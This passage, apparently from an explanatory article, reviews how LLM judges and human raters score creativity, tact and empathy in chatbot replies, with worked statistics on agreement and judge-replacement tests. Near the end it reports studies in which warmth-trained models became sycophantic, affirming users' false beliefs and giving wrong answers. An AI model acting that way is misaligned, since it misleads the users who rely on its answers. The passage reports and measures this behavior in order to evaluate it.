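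The same problem limits defenses against bias. *Fairness Trade-offs in Expert Evaluation* (Borowiecki and Law, 2026) studies human juries, mainly in classical music competitions, and argues that hiding information to prevent bias can also hide part of the quality. For instance, a screen in front of a pianist hides their stage presence as well as their identity. Likewise, stripping all formatting from chatbot replies would stop a judge from rewarding lists, but also from marking down a condolence message for its bullet points.

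## Stories scored for creativity by language models, and tests for replacing human raters

An LLM judge that passes bias audits may still rank stories differently than readers would. Before replacing human raters, an evaluator also has to compare the judge's scores with people's and decide how closely they must match. Published comparisons for creative work have led to quite different conclusions, partly because people agree with one another much more on some tasks than on others.

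### Two hundred stories and one judge

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares volunteers' ratings of 200 short stories with those of an LLM judge. Half the stories came from a Reddit forum where users write stories from a given premise. Five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other half. Without being told who had written the stories, the volunteers and the judge scored each one from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions: authenticity, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, flexibility, novelty, originality, surprise, usefulness, value and overall creativity.

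The 115 volunteers ranged from professors to people outside universities, and each rated as many stories as they liked. They gave 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story. The only AI judge was Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. It scored each dimension in a separate call so that its score for fluency could not influence its score for originality.

Tutone and colleagues measured how well the judge agreed with human raters on the human-written stories. They used Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation based on how often both put the same story of a pair first. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It was highest for elaboration, the richness of a story's detail, at 0.31. They conclude that the judge is unreliable even for human writing.

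However, the judge's scores were so high that they barely ranked the stories. Its average for the creativity of human-written stories was 4.90 out of 5. If it gave only whole points, at most about ten of the 100 stories got less than a 5. If ten got a 4 and ninety got a 5, the judge separated only 900 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Tau-b would then be at most 0.43, even if readers ranked the stories without ties and placed those ten last. A value of 0.23 would mean that readers agreed with the judge on 77% of the pairs it separated. The correlation may therefore be low because the judge rarely distinguished between stories, and paired comparisons might have produced a better ranking.

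The volunteers' ratings are also a weak standard. The study doesn't report how closely the volunteers agreed. When students rated very short stories in the earlier study by Kaufman and colleagues, a single rater's reliability was 0.10. If these volunteers were similar, an average of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.20, and a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.44. Most volunteers were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in translation, so some may have rated the translator's style.

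The judge's preference for AI-written stories is easier to establish, because averages over 100 stories depend less on the reliability of each rating. The table shows how much higher the AI-written stories scored on average than the human-written ones.

| Dimension | Lead according to people | Lead according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Flexibility | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Originality | 0.05 | 0.32 |
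| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Overall creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Tutone and colleagues found that a language model judge rated AI stories significantly higher than human ones on all 11 dimensions, while people did so only on authenticity and elaboration. For overall creativity, the AI stories' lead was almost the same size in the judge's ratings as in people's. The judge's result was significant only because its scores hardly varied, and its lead could not have been larger because it gave every AI story the maximum score of 5. Novelty is better evidence that the judge is biased toward AI stories, because the lead there was 0.55 points larger in its ratings than in people's, a difference of about three times the standard error.

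The Llama judge favored AI writing in general, perhaps because of the polish and formatting that audits have found to sway judges. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but none of the five authors it judged was a Llama model.

The judge and the readers also seem to have used the word "creativity" differently. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration and not at all with surprise. People's creativity ratings were most closely related to novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. Formulas that don't use a judge matched people's ratings no better. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text does not appear word for word on the web, correlated at only 0.07 with people's creativity ratings.

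### Unusual uses and a panel of five judges

Other researchers report closer agreement on much shorter texts. The Alternative Uses Task, a standard creativity test, asks people to list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a fork or a tin can. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, had the language model Qwen3.6-27B score 139 uses that two people had already rated. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the average of the two people's ratings was 0.64 for originality, 0.60 for utility and 0.57 for surprise. The two people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.67, 0.75 and 0.84, respectively. Moon and colleagues therefore treat the model's scores as noisy indications of rank that cannot replace human ratings.

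In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among five LLM judges. The judges scored 950 replies by a small model, ten to each of 95 open-ended prompts. They rated the quality and novelty of each reply and the diversity of each set of ten. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59 for quality, 0.65 for novelty and 0.39 for diversity. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated the sets' diversity 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on average than each of the other judges, all OpenAI models.

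No person rated these replies, and Chen, He and colleagues state that agreement among LLM judges shows consistency, not correctness. All five judges could score elaborate prose highly, as Llama appears to, even if readers would not.

The same paper shows that two measures can both be highly reliable without measuring the same thing. Chen, He and colleagues compared Gemini's diversity scores with a formula based on embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. They calculated each measure's average for 60 combinations of model, dataset and method, then recalculated the averages from random halves of the prompts. The estimated reliability was above 0.98 for both measures, but the correlation between them was only 0.67, so noise cannot explain the difference.

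### Why the results differ

Part of the difference between the results for the stories and the object uses comes from using different correlation measures. Kendall's correlation is usually lower than Spearman's, which Moon and colleagues used. Without ties, a Kendall value of 0.23 would typically correspond to a Spearman value of about 0.34, which is still well below 0.57 to 0.64.

The tasks also differ. Someone judging a use for a tin can considers one idea and can compare it with obvious uses. A story of several hundred words has a premise, plot, style and ending, and two readers may base their scores on different parts. The panel's novelty ratings were also more specific than an overall impression, because each judge compared a reply with ten reference replies to the same prompt.

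Scores correlate more strongly when the quality of the replies varies more. Chen, He and colleagues found that Gemini's novelty scores and an embedding measure correlated at 0.79 across 58,090 replies. The correlation fell to 0.38 among the ten replies that one method produced for one prompt. The measures largely agreed on which prompts and methods led to novel replies, but they agreed much less on which of ten similar replies was the most novel. A model that can distinguish an ordinary use for a fork from a strange one may likewise struggle to rank competent stories.

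The studies also used different judges and raters, so they cannot show how much each of these factors contributes. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) made a larger comparison, testing 11 language models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection it assembled from 20 datasets with human ratings. Agreement with people varied by dataset even when the judge stayed the same. GPT-4o's average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.78 for recipes but 0.26 and 0.22 for two sets of conversations. All the models did poorly at rating how engaging a text was.

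Every model correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts, and more strongly on human-written texts than on machine-written ones. This fits Llama's failure to distinguish the AI stories. However, the groups come from different datasets, so expertise and authorship may not explain the differences. The models in *JUDGE-BENCH* are also much older than today's, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well a current model could judge.

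### People as the standard for a judge

As with the card game, a judge's agreement with people means little without the *human agreement level*, how well human raters agree with one another. The comparison is often unfair to people, because it sets the correlation between two individuals against the judge's correlation with a panel's average. The average is easier to match because it is less noisy than one person's ratings.

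Let r be the correlation between two people and R the reliability of the panel's average, from the Spearman-Brown formula. If everyone's ratings contain the same amount of error, the expected correlations with the panel's average are

another person: √(r × R)

a judge that matches the consensus perfectly: √R

For example, if two people's ratings correlate at 0.3, a panel of ten has a reliability of 0.81. Another person would be expected to correlate with the panel at 0.49, and a perfect judge at 0.90. A judge that correlates with the panel at 0.45 therefore falls short of the human level, even though 0.45 is higher than 0.3.

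The same calculation applies to the object uses and to three tasks from *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026). In that study, three members of the researchers' lab and an LLM judge scored participants' work on each task using the same rubric.

| Task | Two people | Judge and panel average | Another person and panel average (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object uses: originality | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
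| Object uses: utility | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Object uses: surprise | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Image generation | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Outreach messages | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Moon and colleagues report that their judge reached about 95% of the human level for originality. Compared with another person, it reached about 87% for originality and only 65% for surprise. On image generation, the judge did better than expected of another person, so adding it to the panel could be more useful than adding a fourth rater. On the other two tasks, it reached about half the level of another person.

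Comparing a model judge with human raters can also set too high a standard for the model. *JUDGE-BENCH*'s upper bound is the agreement between one person and the aggregate of all raters, including that person. If three people's ratings correlate with one another at 0.3, each person's ratings would correlate at 0.73 with the average of all three, but at only 0.37 with the average of the other two. The model's ratings aren't part of the average, so only the second figure is a fair standard for it.

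The standard is easy to meet when human raters agree little. If two people's ratings correlated at 0.05, another person's ratings would correlate at about 0.08 with the average of three people's. With 100 items, a judge scoring at random would exceed 0.08 about one time in five. Meeting the standard would then show only that neither people nor the judge could provide usable individual ratings.

Agreement with human raters is also not enough to validate an LLM judge, since the raters can be wrong. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that human raters and LLM judges may agree because the same biases affect both.

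### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a procedure for deciding, yes or no, whether a model judge is good enough to replace a person, which can't be determined from correlations. The procedure requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. **Leave one rater out.** For each item, calculate how far the judge's rating is from the ratings of the remaining people. Do the same for the person left out. For numerical ratings, the distance is the square root of the average squared difference.
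2. **Count who is closer.** The judge's advantage probability is the share of items on which it is at least as close to the others as the person is. The person's probability is the reverse. A tie counts for both.
3. **Allow for cost.** Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's probability, because human ratings cost more.
4. **Test the difference.** Use a paired t-test to see whether the judge's probability is significantly higher than the person's reduced one.
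5. **Repeat for every rater and correct the results.** Several tests give a judge several chances to win by luck. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%.
6. **Calculate the winning rate.** This is the share of raters whom the judge beats. It passes with a rate of at least 0.5.

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third rater, Carla, give a story 4, 2 and 5 for creativity, and the judge gives it a 4.

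| Person left out | Judge's distance from the others | Person's distance from the others | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.58 | 1.58 | Tie |
| Ben | 0.71 | 2.55 | Judge |
| Carla | 1.41 | 2.24 | Judge |

Over 100 stories, the counts might look like this, with ε set to 0.20.

| Person | Judge closer | Person closer | Ties | Judge's probability | Person's probability | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
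| Ana | 30 | 34 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
| Ben | 45 | 25 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Carla | 28 | 40 | 32 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.17 |

Ana was closer slightly more often than the judge, but her lead of 0.04 is smaller than the allowance of 0.20, so without a correction the judge would beat both Ana and Ben and pass with a winning rate of 2/3. The correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. Only the result for Ben remains significant, so the winning rate is 1/3 and the judge fails.

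The verdict depends heavily on the allowance, ε. With ε at 0.25, Ana's p-value would fall to about 0.005 and the judge would pass, so evaluators should choose ε before they see the ratings. The winning rate is too coarse for comparing judges, because with three raters it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For comparisons, Calderon and colleagues average the judge's advantage probabilities, which gives 0.67 here. About half of that 0.67 comes from ties, so it does not mean that the judge was closer on two-thirds of the stories.

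Calderon and colleagues tried six language models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets, each with 3 to 13 raters. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than the open-weight models. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, but having the model reason step by step did not. Because the study tried so many combinations, a pass by the best one is weaker evidence than a pass by one chosen in advance.

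A judge can pass the test even when the human raters agree no more often than chance. Suppose three people and a judge each toss a coin to label 100 stories as creative or not. On average, the judge's labels will be as close to the others' as each person's are. With ε at 0.20, the expected difference is four standard errors inside the allowance, so the judge would almost always pass.

### Testing without the same raters throughout

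Calderon and colleagues' test requires the same people to rate every item, which rarely happens on crowdsourcing sites. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws at least three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. It repeats this on thousands of random resamples of the items and ratings. A judge passes if the replacement lowers alpha by no more than an allowed amount in at least 95% of the resamples.

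By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. If alpha among people is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall by 0.06, to 0.34. The allowance grows as people agree less, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha among people is at least 0.2. Even this version could not assess a judge on most of the 200 stories, because they have fewer than three human ratings each.

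Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each judge, they passed in 95 (47%). Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the dataset, so passing on summaries or translations is little reason to trust the same judge with stories.

### CreativityPrism and the choice of a judge

In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Calderon and colleagues' test to build a creativity benchmark. It scores 17 language models on eight tasks, including listing uses for a bottle, writing stories and solving programming problems. Five of the tasks need an LLM judge. For most of these, three computer science researchers rated a sample of the answers, but for one story task Hou and colleagues used existing expert ratings.

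The finished benchmark includes only subjective measures for which human raters' kappa was at least 0.40 and the judge passed the test. The kappas ranged from 0.40 for the originality of a story's thought to 0.66 for the originality of its theme and content. Qwen2.5-72B was tried first as the judge. If it failed, the next options were GPT-4.1, then the average of the two, and finally the judge from the paper that had introduced the task.

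These passes are weaker evidence than they seem because each measure had up to four chances to pass. If an unsuitable judge had a 5% chance of passing by luck and the attempts were independent, at least one of four would pass about 19% of the time. The attempts probably have similar errors, which would make the true figure lower. Testing the chosen judge on new human ratings would remove the problem. Dropping the failed measures also limits the benchmark to the parts of creativity on which people and judges agree most easily. Hou and colleagues note that their samples are small and that their raters are not experts in creativity.

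The benchmark's results also raise doubts about a single creativity score. Models that scored well on one measure of quality or diversity tended to score well on others, but measures of novelty were often unrelated to each other. For example, the correlation between surprise in short stories and novelty in computer programs was −0.25. Hou and colleagues explain that novelty depends on what an answer is compared with, such as existing texts, known solutions or common associations. They therefore advise developers to use the scores closest to their own application. A judge that passes the test for each measure can replace human raters on that measure, but the measures together may not capture a single trait.

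### When more than one rating is defensible

These tests compare a judge with what raters have in common. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines cases where an item has several correct ratings because the instructions are ambiguous or raters have principled disagreements. The usual procedure merges people's ratings into one "gold label" per item and counts how often the judge matches it. The paper argues that the result depends on how raters may answer and on how the evaluator combines their answers and measures agreement with the judge.

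The form of the answer matters. For example, raters might be asked whether the endings of ten stories are surprising. For five stories, every rater thinks both "yes" and "no" are defensible, and 60% choose "yes" when they have to pick one. For the other five, 60% accept only "yes" and 40% accept only "no". If raters can give only one answer, all ten stories show the same 60-40 split and get the gold label "yes".

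Judge X answers "no" for the first five stories and "yes" for the other five. Judge Y answers "yes" for the first five, "yes" for two of the others and "no" for the remaining three.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the gold label | 50% | 70% |
| Raters who accept the judge's answer, on average | 80% | 74% |

Judge Y scores better against the gold labels, but more raters accept Judge X's answers. Judge X loses points on the first five stories, even though no rater objects to its answers there. To detect this, an evaluator has to let raters mark every answer they consider defensible. That takes more effort per item, but the evaluator could do it for only a sample and check whether the judges' ranking changes.

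Marking several answers does not settle the disagreement over the other five stories, where 40% of raters reject the majority's view. A judge can pass Omar and colleagues' test overall and still match the ratings of a minority like this poorly. The researchers suggest running the test separately for each group of raters when the groups are known. Each group then needs at least three ratings per story, so two groups would require at least 600 ratings for 100 stories.

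## Tact and empathy in chatbot replies

Ana gave the promotion reply a 6 for tact because it was kind, and Ben gave it a 3 because it avoided the question. A rubric can split their disagreement into smaller questions that they can answer by pointing to the text. The rubric below divides tact into four parts.

| Part | Question for the rater | Answer for the promotion reply |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the person's situation | Does the reply respond to what the user said about her feelings or circumstances? | Partly. It mentions her preparation but not her disappointment. |
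| Says the hard thing | Would she know the answer to her question, even if it is unwelcome? | No. It gives no opinion of her presentation. |
| Avoids needless hurt | Does every criticism help her understand or do something? | Yes. It contains no criticism. |
| Fits the relationship | Does the tone suit a chatbot talking to a stranger about her job? | Yes. |

Ana and Ben would probably give the same four answers and still disagree about the total. If "yes" earns two points and "partly" earns one, the reply scores 5 out of 8, which is close to Ana's view. If a reply must say the hard thing to pass, this one fails, as Ben thinks it should. The rubric replaces a disagreement about every reply with one about how to weight the parts, and the evaluator can settle that once and publish the decision.

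### When the parts miss the whole

A reply can pass every part and still be tactless. For *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players write emails as a company's HR officer. In one scenario, the player has to refuse a new engineer's request for a private office. A player could sympathize, refuse clearly and politely, and then remind the engineer that he now earns more than in his last job. Nguyen and colleagues consider that reminder highly tactless because it presses him to be grateful and stop asking. Yet an email containing it would not clearly fail any of the four questions above.

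Their solution was to write a separate definition of tact for each of five scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then scored each paragraph from 1 to 7. By these scores, weaker LLM judges tended to prefer blunter emails and stronger judges more tactful ones. Politeness ratings separated the two groups less well, so the tact scores seem to measure something more than politeness. However, the support for the tact scores is that three language models, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5.2, gave highly correlated scores, so the result may partly mean that strong models share a taste in emails.

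An evaluator can test whether a rubric for tact is missing parts by having one panel score the parts and another give each reply a single score for tact. Suppose the summed parts have a reliability of 0.9 and the single scores 0.8. The two sets of scores could correlate at up to 0.85. If they correlate at only 0.60, the parts account for about half of the reliable differences in overall tact. Either the weights are wrong or the rubric leaves out something that people notice.

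### Agreement on 21 parts of empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares experts, crowd workers and LLM judges on 200 conversations in which a person responds to someone's problem. It uses four rubrics with 21 parts in all, and applies each rubric to a different set of 50 conversations. The table shows weighted kappa, which here penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size. The "Experts" column gives the median kappa across the three pairs of experts. The other columns compare Gemini 2.5 Pro and the crowd with the median of the three experts' scores.

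| Rubric | Part | Experts | LLM judge | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Empathy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| | Relevance | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| | Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| EPITOME | Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| | Explores the person's experience | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| | Communicates understanding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Perceived Empathy | Would feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
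| | Would feel validated | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| | Would feel affirmed | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| | Would feel accepted | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| | Would feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| | Would feel seen | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| | Emotional support | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| | Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| | Effort | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Lend an Ear | Validates emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
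| | Demonstrates understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| | Encourages elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| | Gives unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| | Shifts focus to self | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| | Dismisses emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agreed most on observable behavior, such as asking questions or giving advice, and much less on whether a reply showed understanding. In the tact rubric, "says the hard thing" should therefore be easier to score than "fits the relationship".

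Splitting empathy into parts did not clearly raise agreement. Agreement was 0.53 on the single question about empathy and also averaged 0.53 across EPITOME's three parts, although on different conversations. The parts did show where the experts disagreed, but adding parts does not always add information. For eight of the nine parts in Perceived Empathy, the other parts together predicted more than 90% of the variance, so "seen", "accepted" and "understood" measured nearly the same thing.

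Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) reports that models judge almost as well as experts and much better than other people. The comparison with experts slightly favors the models, because Gemini was compared with the median of three experts, which is easier to match than a single expert. Two experts typically agreed at 0.58, but by the formula for human agreement levels, another expert would agree with a panel of three at about 0.68. Gemini's median of 0.60 is still close to that, but it scored only 0.17 on dismissed emotions, which may be the most important part for catching a hurtful reply.

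The comparison with crowd workers is also uneven, because Gemini's prompt contained an explanation of empathic communication and three examples that experts had scored, while most of the crowd workers had little or no training. The three experts were coauthors of the study, and one had trained with another, so part of their agreement may reflect a shared approach.

Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 parts. In one conversation, the supporter answered a complaint with "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive, while four crowd workers read it in four different ways, as validating, encouraging, understanding and dismissive.

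In Perceived Empathy, the people who had asked for support rated how the replies made them feel on six of the parts. Crowd workers agreed with these ratings more than experts did (median kappa of 0.33 versus 0.11), which complicates the case for experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowd workers were both too generous, which would raise the kappa between them even if they ranked the replies differently. A rank correlation would help settle this because leniency doesn't affect it. An evaluator still has to choose between the recipient's experience and an expert standard of good support, much as with poets and students.

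All the replies in this study came from people, some of whom were curt or talked about themselves. Chatbots are more uniformly polite, so judges may find their replies harder to tell apart.

### Refusals that offer support

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot replies to requests about suicide, drugs, weapons, violence and sexual crimes. They wanted a chatbot to refuse such requests in a supportive way. Their rubric has two yes-or-no parts, whether the reply refuses and whether it refers the user to outside help. It also scores replies from 1 to 5 on psychological grounding (using a recognizable strategy, such as calming the person down) and relevance (fitting the user's situation).

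A psychology PhD student and a business-informatics student each rated 50 replies. The table shows their kappa with each other and with the chosen LLM judge, Qwen 3.5 397B.

| Part | Two people | Judge and business student | Judge and psychology student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Refers to outside help | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Psychological grounding | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
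| Relevance | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The judge agreed with people on grounding about as weakly as they agreed with each other, so a better judge alone would not solve the problem. The figures are low partly because this version of kappa treats a 4 against a 5 on the scale as a complete disagreement. The judge came within one point of the two students on 74% and 70% of the grounding scores, and on 82% and 90% of the relevance scores. Even so, the judge is reliable on two parts of the rubric and doubtful on the other two, a difference that a single kappa for the whole rubric (0.61 with one student and 0.57 with the other) does not show.

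Rank correlations for grounding were higher, at 0.60 and 0.68, but they pool replies written under two prompts. One prompt contained only an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the other included a detailed explanation of supportive refusals. Within each prompt's 25 replies, the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.48. The judge could distinguish the two styles more easily than rank replies in the same style.

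The judge also gave higher average scores than either person. For grounding, its average was 0.56 points higher than the business student's and 0.94 higher than the psychology student's. For relevance, the gaps were 0.18 and 0.28. Barmina and colleagues suggest that the judge graded more leniently when a short request gave the chatbot little to work with. The judge also gave high grounding scores to some brief refusals with a list of helplines, though the psychology student scored these replies at or near the bottom of the scale.

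On the full set of 500 requests, the detailed prompt raised the judge's average grounding score from 3.38 to 4.56. The judge is lenient, so both averages are too high. The 1.18-point gain is still accurate if the judge is equally lenient toward replies from both prompts, but not if its leniency depends on the style of the reply. Barmina and colleagues therefore use the judge to compare conditions and treat its absolute scores with caution.

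### When nearly every reply gets the top score

A *ceiling effect* occurs when most items score at or near the top of the scale, leaving little room to distinguish them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ES-MemEval*, encountered one with a benchmark for emotional support over many conversations. GPT-4o rated each dialogue from 1 to 5 for memory, personalization and emotional support. People rated 30 dialogues from each of two versions of Mistral-24B, one given the user's full history and the other given only the most relevant past conversations.

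| Version of Mistral-24B | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 70% | 0.57 | 0.40 points |
| Relevant conversations only | 86.7% | 0.19 | 0.17 points |

The judge and the people agreed more often on the second version, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was much lower. People gave top marks to nearly all of that version's dialogues, so two raters would often have agreed by chance.

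An example with 100 replies and two raters has the same pattern.

| | Rater 2: tactful | Rater 2: not tactful |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: tactful | 88 | 6 |
| Rater 1: not tactful | 4 | 2 |

The raters agree on 90 of the 100 replies. Rater 1 calls 94 tactful and Rater 2 calls 92, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.08 = 0.87. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. If the raters had agreed on 45 tactful and 45 tactless replies, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would be 0.80.

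Chen, Lu and colleagues call their low kappa artificial and prefer exact agreement and the average difference, which do show that the scores were close. But the low kappa in the example reflects a real weakness. At least one rater considered 12 replies tactless, and the two raters agreed on only two of these. Someone who called every reply tactful without reading it would agree with Rater 2 on 92% of replies, more often than Rater 1 does. An evaluator who wants to find tactless replies therefore can't rely on the 90% agreement between the raters.

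Evaluators should therefore publish the full table of counts along with raw agreement and kappa. They should also report agreement separately for each label. For "tactful", this is twice the number of replies both raters gave that label, divided by the total number of times they used it, or 176 / 186 = 95%. For "not tactful", it is 4 / 14 = 29%. They should also include a confidence interval for kappa, which is imprecise here because so few replies were labeled tactless. The interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.6.

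Ceiling effects also limit comparisons between models. GPT-4o gave its own dialogues the maximum score of 5.00 on all three qualities whenever it had access to past conversations, so a better model could not have scored higher. This happened even though the rubric limited generic replies to a 3. More demanding prompts and replies of more varied quality would help.

A pilot can show whether raters use the whole scale. If more than about half the replies get the top score, the evaluator can add replies from older or deliberately blunt models and harder prompts, such as a request to praise a weak poem. The evaluator can also redefine the top score with an example better than most current replies. Paired comparisons can still separate replies that all deserve the top score.

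Adding bad replies also raises reliability, as reply C did in the first example. Evaluators should therefore include enough weak replies to test whether raters notice them, but report raters' agreement on ordinary replies separately. They should calculate a model's average tact from the ordinary replies, or weight all the replies so that each kind counts in its usual proportion.

### Warmer models that made more mistakes

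Tact also differs from agreeableness, the tendency to go along with what the user believes or wants. Raters can easily confuse the two because agreeing is often the pleasant thing to do. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026) that training for warmth alone can make a model less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to affirm a user's belief whether or not it is correct.

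The researchers defined warmth as how much a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, through signs of friendliness, trustworthiness and sociability. They used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies.

The study measured warmth with an automatic score called SocioT Warmth. The small language model GPT-2 calculates how probable a reply is after friendly openings, such as "My friend said" or "My mentor said", and after more distant ones, such as "The stranger said" or "The examiner said". The more probable the reply is after the friendly openings compared with the distant ones, the higher it scores. Human ratings confirmed that the trained models came across as warmer. But the score reflects only wording, so a kind reply that confirms a false belief can score as high as a kind correction.

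The researchers then asked factual and medical questions with known answers. Warmth training raised the share of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Asking each question with and without the wrong belief separated sycophancy from ignorance, since a model that doesn't know the answer should get it wrong both times.

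Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so training on rewritten replies does not by itself explain why the warm models made more errors. Apart from one small model, the warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests, so a developer who checked only those tests and a warmth score would have seen an improvement.

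The five models are from 2024, and the size of the effect may differ for newer ones. The study also doesn't show that warmth necessarily reduces accuracy, and more recent evidence suggests that much of the conflict is avoidable. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scored sycophancy and the acknowledgment of feelings separately in conversations with a simulated user who pressed for a particular answer. An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4% of conversations, but raised its failures to acknowledge the user properly from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth still reduced sycophancy failures, to 24.9%, and acknowledgment got no worse. This prompt was tuned to the study's own rubric, so it may work less well elsewhere.

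The rubric gives the judge a specific test for each quality. For sycophancy, the judge finds the sentence that most favors the user's wishes and considers whether deleting it would change the advice. For acknowledgment, the judge ignores the warm words and considers whether the reply still addresses this particular person. On new conversations, the judge's weighted kappa with human labels was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for acknowledgment.

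### Paired cases in which the user is wrong

If every user in a test is right, a tactful model and an agreeable one may give the same replies. A test can distinguish them by using paired cases in which the user's feelings and opinion stay the same and only the facts change.

Suppose the user who missed the promotion is upset, insists that her presentation had nothing to do with it, and pastes in the board's feedback. In one version of the feedback, the board turned her down because the presentation had no cost figures. In the other, it praised the presentation but wanted someone with more experience.

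| Reply | She is wrong | She is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathizes and agrees | Agreeable but misleading | Tactful |
| Sympathizes and disagrees | Tactful | Kind but mistaken |
| Disagrees without sympathy | Honest but cold | Cold and mistaken |

The same cases can test an LLM judge. The evaluator writes two equally warm replies of similar length, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing, and the judge picks the more tactful reply in each version of the case. The judge passes a pair of versions only if it prefers the disagreement when the user is wrong and the agreement when the user is right. A judge that always prefers agreement gets half the choices right but passes no pairs, while one that guesses passes about a quarter. People should do the task too, since they may also favor agreement.

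When there are no facts to check, the evaluator can specify the honest opinion. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) does this in scenarios where someone asks how their cake tasted and the model is told how many stars the cake deserves. A tactful reply about a two-star cake can be gentle, but it should not leave the baker thinking the cake earned five stars.

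In some cases, the user should state the mistake while asking for something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models refute the same factual error less openly when the user asks for information than when the user asks them to check the claim. For example, the woman could ask for help with an appeal that calls her presentation flawless, and the reply would have to raise the missing cost figures unprompted.

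The conversation should also continue after the first reply, because 94% of the sycophancy failures that Pulipaka and colleagues identified came after it. In one continuation, the user repeats that her presentation was fine. In another, she finds a corrected letter in which the board withdraws its criticism. A tactful model should hold its position in the first case, change it in the second, and remain considerate in both.

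## Character traits of 25 models measured by self-report, human raters and LLM judges

To find out whether a model is tactful, an evaluator can write prompts, collect replies and find someone to score them. It takes much less work to give the model a questionnaire on which it rates statements about its own behavior from 1 to 5. Psychologists call such answers *self-report*. In people, self-report has some predictive value. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites long-term studies in which personality questionnaires predicted divorce, career success and mortality.

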